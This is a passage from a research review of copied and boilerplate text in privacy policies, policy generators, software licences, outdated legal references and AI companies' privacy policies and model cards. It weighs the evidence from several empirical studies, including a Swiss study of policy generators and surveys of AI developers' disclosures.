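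Brackin did not trace any of these sections to a vendor. The paper suggests templates from vendors or larger competitors only as a possible reason why smaller organisations might have the same structure. It also suggests the opposite possibility, that small organisations have no regional sections because they can't afford the lawyers. To test the template explanation, a researcher would need to know which companies bought which template and compare their policies before and after the purchase.

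### Generated policies after the Swiss law of 2023

Templates seem to lose information, but they can also make policies more complete. The main evidence comes from Switzerland, which brought its privacy law closer to the GDPR in September 2023. *Overcoming Language Barriers* covers 35,473 websites, visited about a week before the law took effect and again a month afterwards. It sorts them into three groups: Swiss sites with a mainly local audience, Swiss sites that were also popular in the EU, and sites from neighbouring EU countries with no notable Swiss audience. The EU sites served as a comparison group because the new law did not directly apply to them.

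The researchers found policies on 12,458 sites at the first visit and 14,333 at the second. They used GPT-5 to check each policy for seven statements. Its F1 scores were usually above 0.90 on a test set of 120 hand-coded policies in German, French, Italian and English.

The law seems to have had an effect. Policies on local Swiss sites contained an average of 61.4% of the seven statements before it and 64.9% after it, while the EU average barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%. Among sites that had a policy at both visits, mentions of the right to data portability (taking one's data to another service) rose 4.8 percentage points more on local Swiss sites than on EU sites. Swiss law grants that right but does not require policies to mention it.

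Of the local Swiss policies collected in October, 18.2% named a generator, up from 17.1% in August. Among EU sites, the October figure was 4.8%. The true Swiss share is probably higher, because the researchers could count only policies that credited the tool. SwissAnwalt's terms required users to credit it under threat of legal action, but other vendors' customers may have had less reason to do so.

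Policies that named a generator contained most of the seven statements more often than other policies did:

| Statement | Law that requires it | No generator named | Generator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's identity and contact details | Swiss and EU | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| Purposes of using the data | Swiss and EU | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Automated decisions, if the site makes any | Swiss and EU | 22.6% | 15.1% |
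| Right to see and correct data | EU only | 79.7% | 83.8% |
| Right to deletion | EU only | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| Right to data portability | EU only | 56.0% | 69.0% |
| Right to complain to a regulator | EU only | 53.7% | 68.7% |

The largest gap, 15 percentage points, is for Swiss and EU websites combined and concerns the right to complain, which only EU law requires a policy to mention. It therefore doesn't show a gain in legal compliance by Swiss sites. Among the statements that Swiss law also requires, the largest gain was 9.5 points, for the company's identity and contact details.

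These gaps are also correlations, since site owners chose whether to use a generator, and those who did may already have cared more about compliance. Recent drafting could explain part of the difference too. Policies whose text changed between the two visits contained 76.0% of the seven statements on average, compared with 64.9% for unchanged ones, and many generated policies were new. For instance, the number of local Swiss policies that named PrivacyBee rose from 55 to 177 in the weeks between visits.

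There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because about 95% of the generated policies belonged to Swiss sites, whose policies generally contained fewer of these statements. A comparison among Swiss sites alone might well show a wider gap. The overall pattern held among sites of similar popularity. An experiment that offered a generator to randomly chosen site owners would separate these explanations.

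The study also checked only whether a statement was present. A policy that said "You have the right to delete your data" counted as mentioning deletion, whether or not the company ever deleted data on request. The gap between text and practice can be large. Amos and colleagues compared their policies with a separate measurement that found web beacons, usually invisible images that track visitors, on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites. Only 25.8% of the policies they collected mentioned such beacons in 2019. The two samples differ, and some sites may leave the subject to a linked policy from another company, but neither seems likely to explain so wide a gap.

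A statement about a legal right, such as the right to complain, is equally true of every company the GDPR covers, so readers learn nothing from it about any particular company.

The Swiss researchers may have rated generators more favorably than Pan, Zhang and colleagues did because the Swiss study looked mostly at text that should be the same everywhere, which a template handles well. The apps that Pan, Zhang and colleagues invented differed in their data practices, which most generators could not fully record. A generator can therefore make a policy more legally complete and still omit details specific to the company.

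Automated decisions are the exception in the table, because a site has to mention them only if it makes them. Generated policies mentioned them 7.5 points less often, but this is not necessarily a fault, since the small sites that favour generators probably make fewer such decisions. The researchers had no record of which sites made them. GPT-5 was also unreliable on this question, with F1 scores of 0.73 for German and French policies, 0.60 for English and 0.33 for Italian. The test set contained only 15 policies that mentioned automated decisions, so a single error could change the score substantially.

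The rates for individual generators differ widely from the average. GPT-5 found a mention of automated decisions in 99.2% of policies from the German generator DGD and in 0.6% of those from Datenschutzpartner. The two tools' customers can hardly differ that much, so one vendor probably put the clause in its template and the other left it out. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 may have misread a stock clause the same way every time. A reader who finds the clause in a DGD policy probably learns which tool the site used, but almost nothing about whether the site makes automated decisions.

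### Software licences, competition and disclosure

Standard-form contracts, which one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse, are not necessarily copies of one another. For *What's in a Standard Form Contract?* (2007), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor who later worked on privacy policies, scored 23 terms in each of 647 software licences against the default rules that American sales law applies when a contract doesn't address an issue. Nearly all the licences favoured the seller more than the default rules did, but some did so much more than others.

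Competition did not explain the differences. In *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (2008), Marotta-Wurgler found similar terms in markets with a few dominant sellers and markets with many sellers, and among companies with large and small market shares. In *Are "Pay Now, Terms Later" Contracts Worse for Buyers?* (2009), she found no evidence that companies put harsher terms in licences that buyers could see only after paying. If advance disclosure put pressure on sellers, the licences that buyers could see beforehand should have been better, but buyers who don't read a contract cannot exert that pressure.

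Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor followed 264 consumer software licences from 2003 to 2010 for *Set in Stone?* (2013), and 39% of them changed materially in at least one of 32 terms. On average, the licences became longer and more favourable to sellers. Companies can evidently revise a standard text when they see a reason to, but these studies give little sign that customers prompt the changes. The findings concern software that people mostly bought outright, before today's AI services existed. A large business customer negotiating with an AI developer may have far more influence than an ordinary software buyer had.

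### Why companies copy

Shared vocabulary is the most defensible reason for copying. Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner argue in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997) that a contract term becomes more valuable as more companies use it, because lawyers know it and courts are more likely to interpret it. Their argument about corporate contracts extends naturally to privacy law. "Legitimate interest" is one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows a company to use personal data, and a company that paraphrased it would leave regulators wondering whether it meant something else. Common terms also helped the Swiss researchers, who could ask the same seven questions about policies in four languages partly because the policies dealt with the same legal concepts.

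Legal caution also encourages companies to copy, and often to prefer vague text. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose privacy statements are inaccurate. A specific promise is easier to break than a broad one, and wording that many others have used without trouble looks safer than new wording. Zhan and colleagues similarly argue that, for large developers, a single policy covering every possible kind of data collection is cheap and legally sound.

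The growth of hedged phrases fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In the collection of Amos and colleagues, the share of policies containing "may include" rose by 24 percentage points from its lowest level to its highest, and the share containing "may collect" rose by 22. App stores can also encourage vagueness. Meta told virtual-reality developers in its guidance that a policy did not need to list the exact data and could refer to them "in abstract".

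Cost matters most to small companies. The most popular policy generators in *Overcoming Language Barriers* were free or cost around $100 a year, far less than a lawyer would charge to write a policy. Among the 5,000 most visited sites, 4.2% of policies named a generator, compared with 16.2% in the least visited group. If AI companies follow the same pattern, generated policies should be more common among small firms that build products on other companies' models than among large developers, which employ their own lawyers.

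A template also saves the most money when nobody has to look at it again. According to the review of 290 papers, developers who work alone often treat a privacy policy as a one-time task. This is probably one reason obsolete clauses survive.

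## Outdated legal references and other leftover text

If a company's current privacy policy still relies on a law or programme that has ended, nobody has properly revised that passage since. Outsiders can easily spot this neglect because they need only the policy's text and the end date, whereas checking a statement about data deletion would require access to the company's systems.

An outdated legal reference is evidence only about the passage that contains it. A company can name the wrong law and still describe its data practices accurately. An outdated reference can also still be legally valid. Under the GDPR, for example, references to the 1995 EU directive it replaced count as references to the GDPR. A policy with no outdated references may still be badly neglected, because it may cite no law at all.

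### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The best counts concern two programmes for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Under Safe Harbor, which the European Commission approved in 2000, an American company could receive European data after certifying that it followed a set of privacy principles. The programme relied heavily on companies' own commitments, as *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework* (2024) explains. The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020.

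Wagner found mentions of Safe Harbor in over 15% of policies in early 2016, under 2% in 2018 and 0.7% in 2021. The collection covers 2,181 sites, so 0.7% is about 15 sites at most. If the mix of sites stayed roughly the same, about one in twenty of the policies that mentioned Safe Harbor in early 2016 still did five years later. Mentions of Privacy Shield fell from 27% of policies in mid-2020 to under 20% in early 2021.

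Not all of these mentions were errors. Wagner searched for the programmes' names, so a sentence such as "we no longer rely on Privacy Shield" would count. The court rulings also did not end membership immediately. The US Commerce Department accepted new Safe Harbor certifications until October 2016, and the last ones expired by October 2017, according to a warning letter from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019). So a company could still truthfully claim to be a member in early 2016, although membership no longer made its data transfers lawful. By 2021 any such claim was false. The Privacy Shield figures are harder to interpret, because the Commerce Department kept running that programme after the ruling and members still had to keep their promises.

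The FTC treats a false claim of membership in a privacy programme as deceptive, whatever the company does with people's data. It settled with twelve companies that had claimed current Safe Harbor membership after failing to renew it. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC said this did not necessarily mean they had violated the programme's privacy principles. The FTC brought 39 enforcement actions under Safe Harbor in all, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*, which describes the first three cases under Privacy Shield, against companies that had never completed their certification. The FTC (2020) later finalised settlements with Global Data Vault and TDARX, which had allegedly kept claiming Privacy Shield membership after letting it lapse.

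Most of these companies made false claims about a programme that still existed. The 13 companies that the FTC warned in 2019 are a closer match to an outdated legal reference, because they still claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, which had closed. The warnings do not establish how common the problem was, since the FTC did not check a random sample of policies.

Old technical standards also remain in policies. Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user, was a proposed standard that its developers abandoned in 2018. Wagner found it in almost 32% of policies in 2021, and nearly all of them stated that the site did not honour the signal. Since 2014, California has required many websites to disclose how they respond to such signals, so a lawyer may have kept the sentence deliberately.

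Outdated web addresses could provide similar evidence. Amos and colleagues found six different Google addresses among the ten privacy pages that other sites' policies linked to most often. But their count pools two decades of policies, so it doesn't show how many links stayed in policies after the pages they pointed to were gone.

### The 1995 directive and the old Swiss act

There seems to be no published count of policies that cited the 1995 directive after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) reports a related measure: more than 45% of the policies studied changed between March and July 2018, while some never changed significantly during the study. But its 95% similarity cut-off, the same one Amos and colleagues used, would have missed a revision that only replaced the directive's number with the GDPR's.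 Some of the apparently unchanged policies may therefore have had their citations corrected.

Some wording from the directive's era did survive. In October 2023, the stock sentence in most policies from the generator eRecht24 still offered users the right to "rectify, block, or delete" their data. "Blocking" was the 1995 directive's term, which the GDPR replaced with "restriction of processing". The sentence also left out the rights to data portability and to complain to a regulator. According to *Overcoming Language Barriers*, eRecht24's published checklist had included both rights since at least 2022, so most of its customers had apparently not updated their text. The omission was not necessarily unlawful, because nearly all of these sites were Swiss and only EU law requires a policy to mention those rights.

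The same study cannot show how many policies still cited the old Swiss privacy act after the new one took effect in September 2023. The two acts share a name and a number in the official compilation of Swiss law, and the researchers used one list of search terms for both. The share of policies on local Swiss sites that mentioned either act rose from 35.8% to 41.1%, but some of those policies may have been referring to the old one. Searching for the year of enactment, 1992 or 2020, would distinguish the acts in policies that give the year.

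Checking whether the text has changed is a poor substitute for such a search. Of the 14,333 policies collected in October from Swiss and EU sites, 9,044 had not changed since August. Some of their owners had probably prepared for the new act early, since 29.2% of the policies that displayed a date were last updated in 2023 before the act took effect.

### The pari passu clause

Expensive lawyers also copy clauses they do not understand, so low-cost drafting cannot explain all leftover text. The best-known example, from government bonds, is the subject of *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), for which the law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott examined more than a thousand government debt contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners.

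In a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "with equal step"), a borrower promises that a debt will rank equally with its other unsecured debts. This matters when a company goes bankrupt, because a court divides what is left and gives creditors of equal rank the same proportion of what they are owed. No court can liquidate a country, so it was unclear what the clause added to a government bond. On the narrow reading, the government promised only not to give other unsecured creditors a higher legal rank. On the broad reading, a government that could not pay everyone in full had to pay all creditors of equal rank in proportion. Lawyers copied the clause for decades without agreeing on which reading was right.

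In 2000, a Brussels appeals court accepted the broad reading in a dispute between Peru and the hedge fund Elliott Associates. Peru had restructured its debts, and most of its creditors had accepted new bonds worth less than their original claims. Elliott had bought some of the old debt for about $11 million and demanded full payment. The court blocked Peru's payments on the new bonds, and Peru soon settled with Elliott for more than $55 million to avoid defaulting on them.

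Many lawyers thought the court had misread the clause. They could have added a sentence to new bonds that ruled out the broad reading, yet Gulati and Scott found almost no attempt to clarify the wording in the vast majority of later contracts. They blame the business model of large law firms, which make money by completing many transactions quickly and have little reason to pay anyone to improve a standard form. A lawyer who changed the clause also risked alarming investors or suggesting that older bonds with the original wording did carry the costly meaning.

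The standard wording changed only after a much larger case. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that barred Argentina from paying the holders of its restructured bonds unless it also paid the creditors who had refused the restructuring. Argentina defaulted when the order took effect in 2014. That August, almost fourteen years after the Brussels ruling, the International Capital Market Association (a trade body) published a model clause stating that the borrower had no duty to make proportional payments. Governments began to use it within months.

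Companies removed references to Safe Harbor much faster, probably because the correction was easier. The programme had clearly ended, the GDPR forced many companies to rewrite their policies in 2018 anyway, and deleting the name carried little legal risk. The bond case is a better guide to vague or ambiguous clauses, which don't expire and which a company may hesitate to be the first to change. Employing their own lawyers may not keep large AI developers from reusing such clauses, since the governments and banks that kept reusing the pari passu clause also had lawyers.

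### From named laws to "applicable laws"

Tao and colleagues tracked changes to AI companies' privacy policies and found that some companies have started to remove the names of laws. OpenAI retitled its section on "California privacy rights" as "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to California's privacy act with "local law". Mistral put the GDPR and the California act under a general definition of "Applicable Data Protection Law". xAI made a smaller change, replacing "U.S. privacy laws", which already named no particular law, with "applicable privacy laws".

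Companies have good reasons for the change. Roughly twenty US states now have general privacy laws, and a company that names each one has to revise its policy whenever a state passes or amends a law. A single section can cover them all. More of the people it concerns may also read it, since a user in Colorado would probably skip a section headed "California privacy rights" even if she had similar rights at home.

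A phrase such as "you may have rights under applicable law" is boilerplate. Users have to find out for themselves which law applies to them and what rights it gives them. Outsiders also lose a way to check whether anyone maintains the text, because a reference to "applicable laws" can never go out of date. Wagner could track Safe Harbor only because companies had named it.

When a policy stops naming a law, users lose less if it still lists their rights. A sentence such as "you can ask us to correct or delete your data" is useful without the name of a statute. In March 2023, before it renamed the California section, OpenAI added a right for Californians to correct their personal information. Removing a law's name does more harm when the right becomes conditional, as in "you can ask us to delete your data where applicable law requires it". A company could avoid most of the problem by using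 general wording in the main text and keeping one dated list of the laws the policy covers and the rights each one grants.

The shift is also far from complete. OpenAI and Anthropic still cite specific GDPR articles on international data transfers, and Mistral names the EU AI Act in a supplementary document. Tao and colleagues describe the change as a sign of a trend and give examples, but do not count how many references to named laws disappeared.

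### How to count dead citations in AI disclosures

No one appears to have systematically counted the AI disclosures that cite repealed or revoked laws or orders. An obvious one to look for is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. It led the government to require developers of the most powerful models to report on safety tests, so a system card or a company's safety policy might well mention it. Privacy policies are less likely to mention it, since Tao and colleagues saw little sign that American AI companies had revised theirs in response to the order.

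A researcher would start with a list of legal instruments and the date each one ended. Some, like Safe Harbor, need two dates, one for the ruling and one for the expiry of the last certification. The list could also include renamed bodies, such as the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The next step is to collect dated versions of each document and separate the documents that companies keep updating from those fixed at release. A privacy policy or safety policy on a company's website is supposed to describe the present, so a reference to the revoked order in 2026 would be outdated. A system card records what was true when the company released the model, so the same reference would be an error only in a card published after the revocation, not in one from 2024.

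Software can search for the instruments' names, numbers and abbreviations, but people have to read the matches and decide whether each passage relies on the instrument, mentions it as history or states that it has ended. When Amos and colleagues checked 100 matches for each of their search terms, between 73 and 100 were relevant, depending on the term. Tao and colleagues' collection has only 74 versions of policies and 115 supplementary documents, so researchers could check every match in it by hand. They would have to add system cards and safety policies, which the collection does not cover.

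The study should report outdated references as a share of the documents that cited the legal instrument while it was in force. Suppose 40 of 500 documents cited the executive order before its revocation and 6 of them still did a year later. The rate is 6 in 40, or 15%, because the other 460 documents had nothing to correct. Dividing by all 500 would give 1.2% and make companies look far more careful than they were. The study should also report how many documents name any law at all, because otherwise companies that write only "applicable laws" would get a perfect score.

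Finally, the researcher should check whether the company revised the document after the cited instrument ended. An outdated citation on a page unedited since 2024 may only mean that the company forgot the page. If the company has since updated the surrounding text and put a new date at the top, someone missed the error while editing, which is a stronger reason to doubt how carefully the company reviews the rest.

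## What comparisons of AI companies' privacy policies show

AI companies' privacy policies contain many passages that any rival could publish, along with statements about training, retention and advertising that differ between companies. Researchers have closely read a few large companies' policies, but nobody seems to have measured how much wording those policies share overall.

Tao and colleagues built the largest collection. It covers 11 companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel up to August 2025, with 74 dated policy versions, 115 supplementary documents and 3,463 sentence-level edits between versions. The 74 versions come from only nine companies, because the researchers left out Google's and Meta's general policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral published 47 of the 74, so averages across the collection describe those three better than they describe the industry.

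### Length, reading difficulty and vagueness

The policies average 3,346 words. Tao and colleagues calculate that this is 53.6% longer than ordinary software policies, but their baseline is the 2019 website average from Amos and colleagues. The AI policies are 7% shorter than Wagner's average for 2019 and 20% shorter than Wagner's average for 2021, both of which come mostly from popular sites. Wagner's sites are arguably the better match because ChatGPT and its main rivals are also very popular, so it isn't clear that AI companies write unusually long policies.

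The policies' median reading grade rose from 14.77 in 2023 to 15.74 in 2025, compared with 13.2 for websites in 2019. Some of that 2.5-grade gap probably reflects the passage of time, since the website median rose by 1.3 grades over two decades, a pace that would add about 0.4 in six years. New privacy laws may have sped up the rise, though, and the website median includes many small sites. The increase since 2023 could also partly reflect a changing mix of companies, since Alibaba's first policy in the collection dates from 2025.

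The vagueness share fell from 0.81 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2025, while Wagner's figure for websites in 2021 was 0.72. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as evidence that vagueness increased, but only the number of hedging words per policy grew, from about 200 to 300. Hedging words made up a steady proportion of the text, so the vagueness share may have fallen more because sentences got shorter than because promises got firmer.

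In all these comparisons, the AI policies are mostly newer than the ordinary ones, which date from 2019 or 2021, so a difference could come from the type of product or the years in between. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and call the older figures a historical baseline. They avoided newer policies from ordinary services because many of those services have added AI features since 2022. A better study would compare policies from the same month for equally popular services with and without a chatbot.

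### Copied clauses

Tao and colleagues found two clauses that xAI and Alibaba may have borrowed from Anthropic. Both concern feedback, such as clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon under a chatbot's answer. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that feedback "might arise if, for example, in a given conversation with" its chatbot Claude, a user reported inaccurate information or rated an answer. In October 2024, xAI used the same words about its own chatbot, Grok, with the same example and icons. Its first policy had mentioned only "any feedback from or related to our models" (xAI, 2023).

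Under the other clause, the company stores the related conversation when a user rates an answer. Alibaba's version is almost the same as Anthropic's, with "a prompt" in place of "an Input".

Two examples cannot show how common such borrowing is. The researchers noticed them while reading and did not calculate similarity scores for the whole collection, though with nine companies there were only 36 pairs to compare. They also say the companies may have drawn on an outside template.

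Some shared wording is standard legal language. In 2023, xAI defined an affiliate as "an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with" xAI. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) contains the same definition with OpenAI's name. Corporate lawyers have used versions of this phrase for decades, so neither company necessarily copied the other.

Changes to a borrowed clause can inform readers or mislead them. In a clause borrowed from Anthropic, xAI left out the statement that the company uses feedback for training. A reader who compared only the two clauses might conclude that xAI did not train on feedback, but elsewhere in the same policy xAI (2024) listed feedback among the data it might use to train its models. About two weeks later, xAI (2024) added that it might collect feedback even from people who had opted out of training, which is useful for them to know before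 they click thumbs-down.

Contradictions in a policy may also indicate that its text came from several sources. In its 2023 privacy policy, xAI listed marketing its products as a use of personal information, but in a later section it denied using personal information for marketing. The policy's section numbers also jump from 10 to 12. Hasty drafting could explain both errors without any copying.

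### Edits that follow launches and regulators

Many edits reflect changes in one company's business. In March 2023, in its first policy update after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI added a category for user content, such as prompts and uploaded files. When Mistral launched a product in December 2023, it replaced its statement that it did "not collect private or customer data" with a description of its data collection. A year later it disclosed that users' prompts went to the image-generation firm Black Forest Labs and the search company Brave. That disclosure would be false in the policy of a rival that used other suppliers.

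Small edits can matter too. Mistral promised to use "best practices" to filter personal data, then changed this to "good practices". In its European policy, OpenAI removed "may" from a sentence about aggregating users' data, which turned a possibility into a statement of fact. It later restored the word.

In the best-known case, Italy's data protection regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over alleged breaches of the GDPR, including its transparency rules. A month later, OpenAI added to its privacy policy its legal grounds for using personal data, a notice about model training and text on children's consent. It also published separate documents on opting out and how it develops its models.

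Tao and colleagues describe such matches in timing as correlations, because timing alone doesn't prove that an event caused an edit. AI companies revise their policies so often that some matches will occur by chance. OpenAI published 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. If they had been evenly spaced, a randomly chosen date would have had a 40% chance of being followed by a new version within a month. xAI published at a similar pace. In August 2024, an Irish regulator went to court over Grok's training data, and nearly three months later xAI added a section for Europeans, but it would probably have revised its policy in that time anyway.

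A single decision can also lead to both a model launch and a policy edit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rewrote its policy with more international wording while releasing new models, and a plan to expand abroad could explain both. The researchers picked the 18 events on their timeline by hand, so a different list might have matched the edits just as well.

The content of an edit is better evidence of what prompted it than its date is. OpenAI's additions in 2023 addressed the Italian regulator's complaint about transparency. Few events on the timeline coincided with edits at several companies, so an industry-wide trend is a less likely explanation. The case for Irish influence on xAI is weaker, because in 2023 xAI had already listed its legal grounds for using UK and European residents' data, and the new section mostly expanded on them.

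A privacy policy can also lag behind the product, as OpenAI's did with advertising. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, but its policy of April 30 was the first to state explicitly that it receives purchase data from advertisers. The ads almost certainly prompted this edit, but users in the early tests did not yet have that statement.

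### What six American developers disclose about training on chats

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from six developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They included help pages and notices inside the chatbots, and coded each company's practices by hand. These are some of their results, updated for a change that Anthropic announced that August:

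| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a clear opt-out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot because the company's privacy policy does not mention AI training.

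Anthropic used to be the only one of the six companies that didn't train on chats by default. Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, it trained on a chat only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if Anthropic had flagged the conversation for a safety review. A reader could identify the company from that answer, which therefore carried about 2.6 bits of information. Now that all six train by default, a statement to that effect doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Anthropic's change is consistent with *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026), which tracked policy changes during 2025 and found large technology companies collecting more data for AI training, including people's conversations with AI.

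The companies still differ on retention. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to three or 36 months. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Meta keeps information "as long as we need it", wording that any company could use. The table's retention row omits another finding by King and colleagues, that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

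Policies on minors also differ. Microsoft promises not to train on data from logged-in users under 18, while Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. The researchers infer that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably train on teenagers' chats, because all three let teenagers open accounts and mention no exception for their data. That inference conflicts with the table's entry for Amazon, and it is weaker evidence than an explicit statement would be.

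These documents often don't specify whether a company uses a particular source of training data. Another table in the paper covers eight possible sources for each company, from uploaded files to licensed datasets. Of its 48 entries, 22 are "not specified" and only three are an explicit no. Google's policies, for example, don't mention licensed data, although the press had reported that the company licensed data from Reddit.

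A missing statement can even mean that a company is stricter than its rivals. Tao and colleagues recorded an opt-out from training in the main policies of only two of the nine companies they compared, OpenAI and Mistral. They recorded none for Anthropic, apparently because its users had to opt in at the time.

Even careful readers have trouble extracting plain answers. In their table, King and colleagues credit Google with a clear opt-out, but they write in the text that neither Google nor Meta offers a clear route to one. They also record in a table that Google does not train on uploaded images, but write in the text that it may. Some of these conflicts may be slips, but the answers were also scattered, with OpenAI's alone spread across six documents. Company summaries can also leave out important details. Anthropic told users in its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), that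 it might ask them to confirm their age or identity. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) reports that the new policy introduced biometric identity checks, which the log doesn't mention.

### Larger and more varied samples

Companies outside this small group often disclose much less about AI. *Aligned with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?* (Obar, D'Agostino and Akinyemi, 2025) scored notices from 40 social media companies, retailers and banks, most of which are not AI developers. Each company received a full star, half a star or none on each of ten criteria based on a non-binding 2022 White House document. The average was 2.95 out of 10, and the highest was 4.5. Only 18 companies described how long they kept data, and few explained how their AI systems worked or what the risks were. The notices of 34 companies were written at a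 twelfth-grade reading level or higher.

A company may be able to earn credit on some criteria with a stock sentence. For example, all 40 companies provided information about applicable law, so that criterion cannot distinguish them. Most companies put their details about AI outside the privacy policy.

*AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character* (Chen, 2026) reports a much larger count by the news site Cybernews. Cybernews ranked 500 AI companies and found that 42% did not mention training on user data in their privacy policies and another 21% explained it only vaguely. The article describes these companies as hiding the practice, but a company that doesn't train on user data might also leave the subject out.

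Companion apps vary more than the leading chatbots do. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of platforms that offer romantic AI characters, found that only three let users refuse to have their data used for training. Only xAI's Grok came with any information about the data used to build the model before it learned from users, and that information was the phrase "publicly available information on the internet", which would fit almost any developer.

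### Which passages tell companies apart

Readers can learn the most about a particular company from its policy's retention periods, rules for minors, named outside firms, use of data for advertising and exceptions to the opt-out. The general passages on security, affiliates, business transfers and policy updates tell them very little. Comparing policies can't show whether companies follow them, which only audits of data flows can do.

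The passage on updates is a good example of boilerplate. In its 2026 policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), xAI promises to "publish an updated version and effective date on this page" unless the law requires another kind of notice. OpenAI Foundation (2026) makes the same promise in the same words, in a policy that does not cover ChatGPT. Security warnings differ in wording but not in substance. OpenAI warns that no internet or email transmission is fully secure, and xAI warned in 2024 that no data transmission over the internet is 100% secure.

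The contracts that users accept are also nearly uniform on some subjects. Pandit and colleagues compared the November 2025 terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six companies disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none assured users of accuracy. The terms may differ more in clarity. Two people read each set of terms, and they recorded different information 24 times for Copilot but only twice for Le Chat, though the two services had different pairs of readers.

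Whether a company trains on chats is useful information about a little-known app, but it no longer distinguishes the leading chatbots from one another. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, September 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as all collecting conversations to improve their responses.

Some of the companies now differ clearly in what they disclose about advertising. OpenAI discloses that it personalises ads for users of its Free and Go plans and may receive information about their purchases from advertisers. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Meta revised Facebook's policy in December 2025 to cover using people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads. In July 2026, Anthropic told its users that Claude "remains ad-free", a statement that neither OpenAI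 nor Meta could truthfully copy.

Statements about user choice need more careful reading because the same setting can sound quite different depending on who describes it. Anthropic summarised its 2025 change by saying it may use chats to improve Claude "if you choose to allow us to". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as permission to train unless users turn the setting off. Wheeler adds that Anthropic may still use chats from users who opt out if it flags them for safety review or the user submits them as feedback. A user who read only Anthropic's summary would know they had a choice, but not whether Anthropic would use their chats if they never made it.

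## What surveys of model cards and system cards show

Model cards often lack basic facts about a model's tests and limitations, and much of the text in them comes from a template, an automated tool or the developer's other cards. System cards are longer and emphasise different topics at different companies, but nobody appears to have measured how much wording they share.

### Which sections developers had filled in by 2022

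The best-known survey is now mostly of historical interest. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, as it stood on October 1, 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, and those models received 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to find out which of the usual sections each one contained:

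| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Cards for the most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Even so, fewer than half had a section on limitations or on evaluation. Across the whole site, the shares of cards with sections on training and on environmental impact were rising, while the shares with other sections were falling.

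The rare environmental sections show that near-identical text can be informative. Of the 639 that the researchers found, 542 matched the templates of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, automated tools that build a model and write part of its card. The tools track carbon emissions from training, so the figure can differ between cards even though the wording is the same. A reader could use these sections to compare models, as with the American bank form.

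Many limitations sections were less useful. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Another typical statement was that a model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which is true of every model. By contrast, some cards gave the maximum length of text the model could accept, which a user can check and compare.

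### The download trial

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract more users. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards that averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. For comparison, it randomly selected 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged.

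The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload. To remove trends that affected all models, they calculated

effect = (change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without them)

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%) and by 2.4% for models without them, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

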